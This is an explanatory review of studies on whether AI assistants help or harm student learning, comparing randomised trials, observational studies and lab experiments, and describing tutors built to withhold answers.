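An assistant faces the same problem, because it often can't tell what a student knows. The novice and the advanced student both answered x = 5. Teo and colleagues found that this missing information accounts for a good deal of unnecessary help. When AI models saw a simulated student's reasoning a little at a time, they stepped in on 90 percent of problems in maths, debugging and brain teasers, on average after less than a fifth of the reasoning. When they saw the whole attempt and whether the answer was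 right, they stepped in on 54 percent of problems and interrupted fewer than 3 percent of the attempts that would have succeeded without them.

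## How did students do on their own after getting AI help in real courses?

The fraction experiments by Grace Liu and colleagues were short and weren't part of any course. Students in a real course have grades at stake, and both bad habits and good explanations can have larger effects over a term. In two randomised trials in courses, students did worse after getting AI help, while in a third, larger trial they did better. Two non-randomised studies of ordinary schoolwork suggest serious harm.

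### Two chatbots in Turkish maths classes

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known of these trials with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). In each 90-minute session, a teacher went over a maths topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without AI, books or notes.

The trial's three groups differed only in the help they got during practice. One used GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its instructions were little more than to help the student with the problem. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but was a guardrailed tutor, designed to give hints, questions or partial steps instead of complete answers. Its instructions included the correct solution to each problem, common student mistakes, and a rule against revealing the answer.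 The control group had what Knowledge at Wharton calls "traditional resources", such as the textbook.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than the control group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17 percent lower than the control group. These percentages are relative, so if the control group had averaged 60 marks, the GPT Base students would have averaged about 50. The GPT Tutor students did about as well as the control group.

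The guardrails removed the harm but didn't raise exam scores. Students with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* notes that students who had practised on their own did just as well on the exam.

Bastani and colleagues blame the harm on students using GPT Base as a "crutch". Another possible cause is GPT-4's mistakes. Without the solutions in its instructions, it answered only about half of the problems correctly, and its errors were usually in method rather than arithmetic, so some students may have learned a wrong method. GPT Tutor both gave hints and had the right solutions, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the protection came from each. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which should reduce the harm from bad explanations but makes copying the answer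 more tempting.

The students took the exam right after practicing. According to the Bjorks, a test given that soon tends to make easy help look more effective than it is, so the GPT Base students might have been even further behind a week later. For the same reason, a later exam might have shown a difference between the GPT Tutor students and the control group, in either direction.

### An assistant that few students opened

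The University of Maryland wanted to test its own AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes how Jing Liu, an education researcher there, randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their classes in the autumn of 2025. The other 15 taught without it.

The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on slides, readings and other materials that each instructor chose. Instructors could set it to answer questions directly, the default, or to guide students toward an answer. In the default mode, it mostly synthesized material that students could have opened themselves.

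In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) compared the final grades of 2,379 undergraduates in classes with and without an AI assistant. Between sections of the same course, grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in the sections with the assistant. When the comparison also included pairs of similar courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower with the assistant. If the assistant had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap as large as this second one between 5% and 10% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%.

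Students also did less on the course website. In sections of the same course, page views fell by 0.37 SD and the number of days students were active fell by 0.51 SD. Participation, which includes discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments, fell by 0.90 SD. Some of the drop in page views may be harmless, since a student who asks the assistant when an essay is due doesn't have to look for the date. Skipped quizzes and discussions are harder to explain that way.

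About 74 percent of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions. Only 11 percent involved practice or preparing for tests, and 0.7 percent were for feedback on the student's own work. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to college.

Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, doesn't believe that the assistant caused losses this large. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) points out that only about 15 percent of students with access ever used it, and about 40 percent of those users had a single session. Most of the use came from one or two science and maths courses, around exam dates, and only two instructors had the guiding mode on at the end of term. Bartanen considers this hardly a test of tutoring and says that such large effects from so little use "lack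 face validity".

Simple arithmetic supports the objection. If the assistant had harmed only the 15 percent who used it, each of them would have had to lose about 2.5 SD to bring the average down by 0.37 SD:

0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5

That would move a typical student almost to the bottom of the class, often after one session. For participation, the same calculation gives an implausible 6 standard deviations. So if the effect is real, the assistant must have changed the behaviour of students who never opened it.

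Grades fell even among students who never used their university's AI assistant, perhaps because its presence made AI use seem expected or permitted, according to *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post hostile to AI in schools. Those students could have been using ChatGPT at home. If so, the harm came from the university's apparent approval, and a better assistant with the same approval might have done just as much harm.

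Chance differences between instructors could also explain part of the result. The trial had 2,379 students, but it randomised instructors, and there were only 30 of them. If a few of the 15 with the assistant graded more strictly or set fewer online activities, grades and participation would have been lower in their classes even if students learned just as much. Final grades also don't measure only unassisted work, because they usually include homework that students can do with any chatbot.

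The paper's title has changed since October, when it was *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*. The newer title refers to "access" to a tutor, which is more accurate because most students never opened it. Jennifer King Rice, the provost who commissioned and co-authored the study, told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that "we don't have clear findings from the study". The university is still holding off on a wider release, which seems right. The trial gives no reason to expect that turning on an assistant and leaving students to use it on their own will raise grades, but it is weak evidence that doing so lowers them by a third of a standard deviation.

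### Tools that instructors designed themselves

A larger trial, published a month later, found the opposite. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Its authors include Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who also worked on the Turkish trial.

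Li and colleagues asked instructors to design whatever AI tools they thought would help their own students, and provided technical support. Some instructors built coaches that asked questions, some built tutors for exam practice, and others had AI play a client or a manager whom students had to interview. Most required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer.

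The researchers randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term. They measured learning mainly with supervised exams on paper, and had results from the same classes in earlier terms. This allowed them to use a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in classes with the AI) − (change in classes without it)

If scores rose by four points in the classes with AI and by one point in the others, the estimate would be three points. The method accounts for some classes always scoring higher than others, and for anything that raises or lowers scores everywhere.

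The AI tools raised exam scores by 0.32 SD when the researchers counted every student equally and by 0.26 SD when they counted every class equally. Both effects are large on Kraft's scale, though the second could plausibly be as small as 0.02 SD or as large as 0.51 SD. Students were no more engaged or satisfied than before.

Li and colleagues credit the gains to instructors, who know their students. But the trial had no group with a generic chatbot, so it can't show that a standard tool would have done worse. Designing the tools may also have improved the teaching itself. For instance, some instructors read the chat logs to find out what confused their students, and could then have explained it better in class. The trial was also too small to show which of the many designs worked.

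The Maryland instructors also had some control, since they chose the materials and could switch on the guiding mode, but almost none of them used that mode, and most students ignored the AI. In the other trial, instructors built AI into their courses with a purpose. Given this difference, the two trials agree better than their headline results make it seem.

### Chinese students who started using AI on their own

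These trials followed students for a term at most, with tools that a researcher, university or instructor had chosen, whereas most students choose their own. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) used 30 months of records to follow 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. The share who used AI rose from almost none in 2022 to about 80 percent by June 2025.

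The study also uses difference-in-differences, but students chose whether to use AI instead of being randomly assigned. It compares the change in students' scores after they started using AI with the change over the same months among students who never did. The starting dates come from a June 2025 survey. Teachers told students to look up when they had registered for each AI app instead of relying on memory.

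Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, and each assignment took them 45 minutes instead of 64. Their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20 percent lower.

Strömberg and colleagues rescaled the scores to make 100 the average among students who hadn't started using AI, so the 20 percent loss is a fifth of that average. If the average had been 70 marks, AI users would have scored about 14 marks lower than they would have without AI. The figure doesn't mean that 20 percent of students did worse, or that the county's average fell by a fifth, since some students never used AI.

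The loss is 1.4 standard deviations, which would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. It looks so large partly because the researchers averaged each student's marks across seven to nine subjects. Averaging evens out good and bad subjects, so students' averages are closer together than their marks in any one subject. Measured against the spread within a single subject, the loss is about 0.7 standard deviations, which would still be one of the largest effects in education research.

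Losses were largest in politics and other social science subjects, at 27 percent, compared with 22 percent in maths and science, 17 percent in English and 9 percent in Chinese. High-achieving students lost more than others. This fits the prediction that finished answers do the most harm to people who could have worked them out, although high-achieving students also had more room to decline.

Strömberg and colleagues think most of the loss comes from students who had AI do their homework. They didn't see anyone do this, but 81 percent of AI users finished their homework much faster than even the fastest non-users. These students' homework scores were about what the AI tools would have got on similar problems, and their exam scores were poor. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well on exams.

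This last result doesn't show that other students would do equally well if someone made them spend the same time, though some readers have taken it as evidence that students can use AI without harm if they use it well. Benjamin Riley, a critic of AI in schools, objects in *The 50 Percent Problem* that hardly any students kept up long hours after they started using AI. Strömberg told him that only 20 AI users ever averaged 75 minutes on homework, each in a single month. More than five months after starting, only four spent longer than 65 minutes. Students who keep working just as hard when they no longer have to are also likely to be unusually motivated. Strömberg and colleagues found that these students' earlier marks were no better than those of other AI users, but marks don't fully capture motivation.

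The main finding depends on a similar assumption, that AI users' scores would have followed the same path as non-users' scores if they hadn't started using AI. That would be wrong if students tended to turn to AI when they were losing interest in school or falling behind, because their marks would have dropped anyway. The loss was small in the first month and grew over the next five, which is some reassurance because it fits with students gradually stopping practising. But students who were losing interest might show the same pattern.

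The study also reports losses of 24 percent on the high-school entrance exam and 18 percent on the college entrance exam, but only two years or more after students started using AI. Since the records end in mid-2025, those students must have started by mid-2023, when few of their classmates used AI and the tools were weaker, so they may not be typical. The harm also seems to be shrinking. Students who had used AI for five months were about 25 percent behind in early 2023 and about 16 percent behind by June 2025.

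### Word problems and graph problems

Strömberg and colleagues relied on students to say when they had started using AI. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) instead used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform that millions of students use each year. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot and answer within seconds, with graph problems, which were much harder to hand over because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

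If students had simply become faster or lazier, or if the platform had changed, the time they spent on both kinds of problem should have changed. If they were using chatbots, time should have fallen mainly on word problems, and only after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The researchers tested this with an equation of roughly this form:

log(time on a topic) = topic + quarter + β × W × T

The "topic" term accounts for some topics always taking longer than others, and the "quarter" term accounts for changes over time that affect all topics. W is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, and T is the number of quarters since ChatGPT's release. β measures how much faster time spent on word problems fell than time spent on graph problems. For college students it was −0.0284, or about 2.8 percent per quarter, which adds up to a fall of about 27 percent relative to graph problems over 11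 quarters.

| Students | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems |
|---|---|
| Grade 5 | No detectable change |
| Middle school | −9% |
| High school | −31% |
| College | −27% |

The age pattern fits too, since younger children have less freedom to use chatbots. Rismanchian and colleagues also looked at a college placement test on the same platform, which some students take under supervision and others take at home. Time spent on word problems fell by about 12 percent relative to graph problems among students at home, but didn't fall among supervised students. Together, these results make it hard to doubt that many students were using AI on word problems.

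The evidence that they learned less is weaker. It comes from 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions on the supervised placement test. Relative to graph problems, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25 percent after ChatGPT's release. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a 25 percent drop would take a student from 60 percent correct to about 53 percent. The true drop in odds could be anywhere from 2 to 44 percent.

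On unsupervised tests, the odds of getting a word problem right rose by 85 percent, while scores fell under supervision. These changes could have different causes, though Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could explain both. We would expect the unsupervised rise if students had AI answer the test questions, whatever they had learned beforehand. The supervised fall could have come from anything that made students worse at word problems in particular, such as weaker reading after the pandemic, since these records begin in 2020. AI use during study could plausibly explain the fall, but the unsupervised rise doesn't rule out other explanations.

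The researchers couldn't follow individual students from copied homework to a failed test, because the study times and the test answers come from different groups of students. The records also don't show directly who used AI. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, the company that owns ALEKS. FutureEd quotes Rismanchian as worrying that the same thing is happening in writing and science, but the study covers only maths.

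### Five studies, different comparisons

The studies disagree partly because they compare AI use with different things.

| Study | Who decided which students used AI | Comparison | Measure of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Researchers, at random | Practice without AI | Exam in the same session |
| Jing Liu and colleagues | Researchers assigned instructors at random, but students chose whether to use the assistant | Similar classes without the assistant | Final grades |
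| Li and colleagues | Researchers assigned classes at random | Classes that had to wait | Supervised exams |
| Strömberg and colleagues | The students | Students who never started | Closed-book exams |
| Rismanchian and colleagues | The students, unobserved | Problems that are hard to paste into a chatbot | Supervised placement test |

Only the Turkish trial compared practice with AI to practice without it and controlled which students had access. It gives the clearest evidence of cause, but it covers a single session with an old model. In the two university trials, students in the comparison classes could still use ChatGPT at home. Those trials estimate the effect of adding a course's own AI when students already have other AI, so a gain there is compatible with the losses in China. A course tool that makes students try first might help by drawing them away from a chatbot that doesn't.

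The Chinese and ALEKS studies describe what students do when nobody is managing their AI use, which no trial with an assigned tool can show. But they can't separate the effect of AI from students' reasons for using it, which can also make AI look better than it is. Barshay describes another study by Jing Liu, of Goblins, an AI maths tutor available to 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all, but the regular users may simply have been keener on maths.

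Strömberg and colleagues note that their 20 percent loss is similar to the 17 percent in Turkey, but percentage losses are hard to compare across exams. A 17 percent loss is about 5 marks if the average is 30 and nearly 14 if it is 80. The Turkish loss also appeared within 90 minutes, while the Chinese one took months. Strömberg and colleagues suggest this is because the Turkish chatbot already had the practice problems loaded, so students could get answers at once, while the Chinese students had to learn how to get their homework done with general-purpose tools.

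None of the five studies tested an AI that redirected students to a source such as the textbook, so they can't show whether doing so would have helped students learn more. The Maryland trial comes closest because it recorded how often students opened the course pages. Students opened these pages less often when they had the assistant, but page views can't show whether they were skipping the readings or just the timetable.

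## Why do some experiments find harm and others gains?

It is hard to say why the course trials disagree, because a school term involves so much besides AI. Short experiments give researchers more control, but their results conflict too. Grace Liu and colleagues reported in April 2026 that people who had spent 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant did worse afterwards than people who had worked alone. Contractor and Reyes reported in the October 2026 version of their paper that students who could use AI while studying learned more than students who couldn't.

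### Fewer problems solved, more facts remembered

Liu and colleagues ran three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In each one, some people practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar and then lost access to it, and everyone did three final problems alone. People could skip any problem without penalty.

| Experiment | Solved alone, AI group | Solved alone, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
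|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The uneven exclusions in the first experiment probably exaggerate the harm. In the second, the researchers excluded similar shares of both groups, 12 percent with AI and 13 percent without. The gap in problems solved was 6 points, down from 17 in the first experiment. That is 0.20 SD, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.36. Among people who got the whole pretest right, the gap was about the same, with 78 percent solved in the AI group and 85 percent in the other. The difference in skipping could be due to chance.

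A skipped problem counted as a wrong answer, so some of the harm may come from people giving up. In all three experiments, the extra skipping was about half as large as the gap in problems solved, although some people who skipped would have got the problem wrong anyway. Giving up is an especially likely cause in the reading experiment, because the control group can't have become much better at reading over five practice questions.

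Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a 500-word essay on the topic. Some students could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o. On tests taken without AI, these students scored 0.28 SD higher than the others at first and 0.21 SD higher a week later. They also wrote better essays without help a week later, by 0.24 SD.

These gains are somewhat uncertain. More students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, but if AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap as large as the one on that test about 7 percent of the time. The result isn't unusual, though. Contractor and Reyes found an average gain of 0.19 SD across 14 other randomised experiments that gave learners AI and then tested them without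 it. Some of those experiments used specially designed tutors instead of an ordinary chatbot.

Programmers did worse with the same model, GPT-4o, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half had an assistant that could write all the code. On a quiz minutes later, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the control group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs Tamkin. (The paper itself reports a gap of 4.15 marks out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance.

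| | Liu and colleagues, fractions | Contractor and Reyes | Shen and Tamkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of practice | 11 or 12 problems | Up to 35 minutes | Two tasks, up to 35 minutes |
| Control group's work | Same problems, alone | Reading, searching and writing | Writing and fixing code |
| Pay | Flat fee | Lottery tickets for good results | Flat fee |
| Test | At once | At once and a week later | Within minutes |
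| Result with AI | Worse | Better | Worse |

The experiments differ in so many ways that any one difference could seem to explain the results. Other studies help narrow down the possible explanations.

### Asking for answers or for explanations

Perhaps AI harms people who ask it for answers and helps people who ask it for explanations. In the second fraction experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. Among the undergraduates who used AI, 61 percent used it only to support their own work, 9 percent only had it do the work for them, and 27 percent did both. This difference in use could explain why the average effects were opposite.

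But people chose how to use the AI, so comparing them by how they used it can be misleading, as Liu and colleagues' data show. Thirty-seven people in the AI group said they hadn't used it, and they later solved 89 percent of the problems, compared with 77 percent for the control group. Neither group had practised with AI, so AI can't have caused the difference. It may be chance, or people who ignore available answers may be better at fractions or more determined. The pretest had shown no significant difference between these groups, so we can't rely on it to establish that people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers were alike to begin with.

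Groups like these can also be very small and hard to define. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes counted 32 percent of AI users as having AI do the work for them. In the October version, they counted 9 percent, which is only about six students. Those students scored 0.24 SD below the control group a week later, but we can learn almost nothing from a difference based on so few people.

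Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the programmers with AI into six groups of two to seven people.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
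| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three groups averaged about 69 percent, close to the control group's score. So even if their way of using AI caused their better scores, it only helped them avoid a loss. Asking for an occasional explanation wasn't enough to avoid that loss, since 21 of the 25 programmers with available recordings did so at least once.

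*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, October 2026) looked more closely at what people type. In the study, 111 people used GPT-5.5 to help them finish a game of Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. The researchers told the assistant to coach players but to give them the best move if they asked. The players then finished two similar games alone.

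Players who more often explained their own thinking to the assistant did better when they later played alone (correlation 0.36). Players who more often asked directly for a move did better while they had the assistant (0.38) but worse alone (−0.22).

One player asked "where?!" and then typed "now?" four times. This player narrowly won with the assistant's help, then averaged 24 of the 64 discs alone. Another player proposed a move because it would flip the most discs, and insisted that the opponent couldn't reply by taking the corner. This explanation let the assistant correct the mistake by pointing out that the opponent could take the corner along a diagonal, which the player hadn't realised was allowed. This player averaged 36 discs alone.

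Players who were already thinking hard about the board may have had more thoughts to share. Li, Bianchi and colleagues found no link between players' skill before they had the assistant and thinking aloud, but they admit that their measures of skill barely predicted how well people played. They also rewrote some of the players' real messages and found that turning one into a direct request made the assistant more likely to name a move. The study doesn't show that this change in wording affects what the player learns.

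Experiments that randomly assign people to different ways of using the same AI give better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six, including the Turkish maths trial. In four, people who were steered towards working with the AI instead of handing work over to it had later scores 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher. In another, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the AI but didn't raise their exam scores. So how people use AI probably affects what they learn, but getting them to copy less may not be enough.

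Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, instead randomly varied the penalty for getting help. They had 124 people put six objects in order from a set of clues. During practice, some could give up a small part of their score to have a simulated AI reveal where one object went. People asked for help 6.7 times on average when the penalty was low and 3.3 times when it was higher.

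Everyone later worked without help. The group without AI had improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for the group with expensive help and 1.32 for the group with cheap help. Accuracy was similar in all three groups, and the evidence for a difference in improvement is weak. How often people asked for help didn't predict their improvement once the researchers accounted for their starting ability and how long they worked before asking. People who worked alone for longer before asking improved more, but they also chose how long to wait, so waiting may not have caused the improvement.

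### Fixed time and free time

People may learn less with AI because they finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes largely ruled this out in their experiment, since both groups spent about 33 of the 35 minutes studying. Students with AI spent 5.3 percentage points less of that time writing and 4.4 points more reading and searching. The extra reading and searching came to less than two minutes, so it probably doesn't explain their higher scores on its own. The AI's explanations may also have helped students get more out of their reading.

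Contractor and Reyes warn that students doing ordinary coursework might use AI to save time, as the Chinese students in Strömberg and colleagues' study did.

Liu and colleagues gave people a fixed number of problems, so anyone who typed "answer?" could get through practice quickly. Shorter practice may explain some of the harm in their experiments. Shorter practice explains less of the harm to the programmers, who finished only about two minutes sooner with AI. In the logic-puzzle experiment, the groups with AI still seemed to improve less, even though everyone practised for 20 minutes.

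### Testing at once or a week later

The Bjorks' theory predicts that immediate tests make easy help look more effective than it is. If that is right, the disagreement is more puzzling, because the harm appeared on immediate tests, while the undergraduates' gain was still there a week later.

An immediate test might also pick up a reaction that soon passes. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels like more effort. People who have just lost access to their assistant might skip problems for that reason but be willing to try again the next day. Or the reluctance might build up with each use, which an immediate test can't show.

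In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) proposes a way to test what people learn from AI fact-checking tools. The final test comes after a delay, so that researchers don't mistake a brief effect for a lasting one, and uses new material, so that they don't just measure memory for earlier answers. The fraction experiments had neither safeguard. One of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already come up in practice. The control group had tried to solve it a few minutes earlier, while some people in the AI group had probably copied the answer.

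### Pay and effort

Liu and colleagues told people their pay didn't depend on getting answers right. Shen and Tamkin also paid a flat fee and asked programmers to work as fast as they could, although the programmers knew a quiz would follow. Contractor and Reyes told students their main task was to learn, and gave them lottery tickets for correct test answers and good essays, with 30 prizes of $100. Students with a reason to learn may have been more likely to use AI to understand the topic, while people on a flat fee had more reason to finish quickly.

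Pay can't be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues paid people for each puzzle they solved, including those they solved after losing access to the AI, and still found no gain from having had it earlier.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards in an experiment with 704 people who practised fractions. Some could earn ten points for a correct answer if they had asked the assistant for no more than general guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the complete answer. The researchers found no evidence that this reward changed how often people asked for answers or how well they did on the final test. Feedback about what their requests meant for their own learning did lead people to ask for answers less often.

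People earned points for doing more of the work during practice, so they could earn them without caring whether they remembered the method. None of these experiments gave everyone the same AI and randomly chose who got paid for their final test score, so we can't tell from them whether pay explains the disagreement.

### What the control group was doing

The results make more sense when we consider what people would have done without AI. In the fraction experiments, the control group practised the skill that the final test measured. Most participants could already do basic fractions, and anyone who got a problem wrong saw the correct solution. They had little to learn from AI, but they could easily use it instead of practising.

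The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. This group learned more even though four of the 26 ran out of time on the second task, and the largest gap in quiz scores was on questions about finding errors.

The undergraduates knew little about their topics, answering only 30 percent of questions correctly before studying. AI could explain the topics to them, and it mostly saved them time on drafting the essay, while the test asked about facts and concepts. So AI may do harm when it replaces practice in the skill being tested, and help when it explains something people don't know and leaves them to do the rest. This fits the three experiments better than the other explanations do, but a pattern that fits only three results is easy to find. It also doesn't explain why students who had spent less time on their essays wrote better ones a week later, though that difference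 could be chance.

Othello may be a mixed case, because the assistant could teach players about strategy but could also choose their moves. Li, Bianchi and colleagues found almost no difference in later play. People who had used the assistant did better by an average of a quarter of a disc per game than 100 people who had practised without it.

Liu and colleagues may also have given their control group a small advantage. In the second fraction experiment, they strongly encouraged that group to use pen and paper and take their time, and they gave similar advice about taking time in the reading experiment. They encouraged the AI group to use the AI but didn't advise them to take their time, so some of the gap may come from the advice.

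Trattner recommends comparing people who practise with AI to people who practise without it and people who don't practise at all. None of these experiments included a group that didn't practise, so they can show that people learned less with AI than they would have by working alone, but not that AI left them less able than before. In the second fraction experiment, people who mainly asked for answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the final problems than on the pretest. But the final problems were harder, and people who hadn't practised might have done just as badly.

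The relevant comparison depends on what a student would do without the assistant. The fraction experiments are a reason not to use the assistant if the student would otherwise work through the exercises. But if the student would otherwise give up, even an assistant that teaches less than practice might be worth using.

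## Do tutors built to withhold answers protect learning?

If copying answers replaces practice, a tutor that won't supply them should protect learning. In the Turkish maths trial, the tutor that gave hints prevented the losses that came with an ordinary chatbot, but its users did no better on the exam than students without AI. Later trials of tutors with guardrails have found gains ranging from tiny to large. Most compared the tutor with ordinary lessons, human tutors or other software, so they tested the whole package and can't isolate the effect of withholding answers.

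### How developers keep a tutor from giving the answer

The simplest way to make a tutor withhold answers is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the student's messages. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the maths platform Eedi, includes the full prompt for a tutor they tested in UK schools. One line is "Do not give the student the answer." Others tell the tutor to ask only one question at a time and to let students leave when they want.

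A model that follows the rule to withhold answers can still give bad hints if it gets the problem wrong or misjudges what confused the student. Developers can reduce this risk by storing correct solutions and common mistakes. The Eedi platform has more than 60,000 multiple-choice questions, and each wrong option matches a known misconception. When a pupil picks a wrong option, Eedi adds the solution and an explanation of the likely mistake to the prompt, so the model mainly has to turn them into a helpful question.

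*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026) describes a university tutor whose quizzes use 435 stored questions with stored hints instead of a live model. None of the hints reveals the answer. After answering, students see an explanation and the passage from the course text that supports it. The tutor's chat mode also directs students to the primary source by letting them open the passages behind each explanation. Shapiro and Lindemann haven't measured whether students learn more this way, and students can skip a quiz question to see its explanation without trying it.

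Other tutors make sure that help follows an attempt. In the UK trial, Eedi opened a chat automatically when a pupil got a question wrong. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested NUMI, a practice platform, in American middle schools. In one version of NUMI, pupils must get three questions in a row right before moving on, so getting help with one answer isn't enough.

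A person can also check the AI's messages before pupils see them. In the UK trial, a qualified teacher approved, edited or replaced each one. Tutor CoPilot, a tool from Stanford University, instead offers a human tutor three replies to choose from. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a trial of the tool with 1,000 elementary-school pupils. Those whose tutors had it were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and their tutors more often asked them to explain their thinking.

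Finally, developers can train a model to teach. Google gave LearnLM, the model in the UK trial, extra training in tutoring conversations, and has since built the same abilities into Gemini. But LearnLM also had a detailed prompt, stored solutions and a teacher checking its work, so the trial can't show how much the extra training helped.

### One mistake, with a plain chatbot and with hints

Google and Eedi's sample prompt includes a question about the value of 2r² − 4r when r = −2. Suppose a student gets 0 and asks for help. A plain chatbot would probably write out the solution:

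2(−2)² − 4(−2) = 2 × 4 + 8 = 16

The student can copy down 16 without finding out what went wrong. Two different mistakes lead to 0. Thinking that (−2)² is −4 gives −8 + 8, and thinking that −4 × −2 is −8 gives 8 − 8.

A guardrailed tutor could start by asking for the value of (−2)². If the student says 4, the mistake is probably in the second half, and the tutor can ask about −4 × −2 instead. If the student says −4, the tutor can give more help in stages:

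| Hint | What the student still has to do |
|---|---|
| Squaring a number means multiplying it by itself, so what is −2 × −2? | Work out the sign, then finish the problem |
| A negative times a negative is positive, so −3 × −3 = 9 | Apply the rule to −2, then finish |
| (−2)² = 4, so the first half is 2 × 4 | Work out the second half and add |

The last hint gives away the step that the student didn't understand, so the tutor should follow it with a similar question, such as the same expression with r = −3, which comes to 30. Otherwise a student could click through the hints to get the answer. Maier and colleagues note that in older tutoring software, students who kept asking for hints until they saw the answer tended to learn less.

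### Study modes in ordinary chatbots

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer this approach in their general-purpose assistants through ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode. Maier and colleagues describe all three as emphasising guiding questions and support for the learner's own reasoning. But learners have to opt into these modes, and a student who wants the answer can use the ordinary assistant instead, so they are most useful to people who have already decided to do the work.

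Guided Learning does sometimes give answers. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a report by Google and Fab AI on a trial in Sierra Leone, found that 76 percent of Gemini's messages contained a question that helped pupils with the next step, while 2 percent gave a direct solution. But pupils focused on getting answers in only 5 percent of conversations, so these figures don't show how often the mode gives solutions to students who keep demanding them.

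### Guided tutors compared with other teaching

The Sierra Leone trial covered 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. For eight weeks in late 2025, teachers in half the classes, chosen at random, were meant to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons. In those lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. The other classes had their usual lessons, although their teachers had received the same training.

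Scores in the Guided Learning classes rose by 0.26 SD more than in the others, which is large on Kraft's scale, but the true effect could be from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside company to write and run the tests. Stronger pupils gained more, and the estimates imply a gain of only about 0.06 SD for a pupil who started one SD below average.

Pupils in the Guided Learning classes had an AI that withheld answers, but they also got computers or tablets, worked in pairs and followed a new lesson structure. Any of these could have helped, and the report credits the teachers as much as Gemini. A version of Gemini that explained everything might have done as well in the same lessons.

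Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with a stronger alternative, a well-designed class based on active learning. They built the tutor for a Harvard physics course and had each student take one lesson with it and another in the class, in random order. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, report that students learned roughly twice as much with the tutor, as measured by a test immediately afterwards. As Shapiro and Lindemann point out, the tutor came with structured content and teaching guidance, so the result doesn't apply to chatbots in general. The study also covered only two lessons and had no later test to show whether the advantage lasted.

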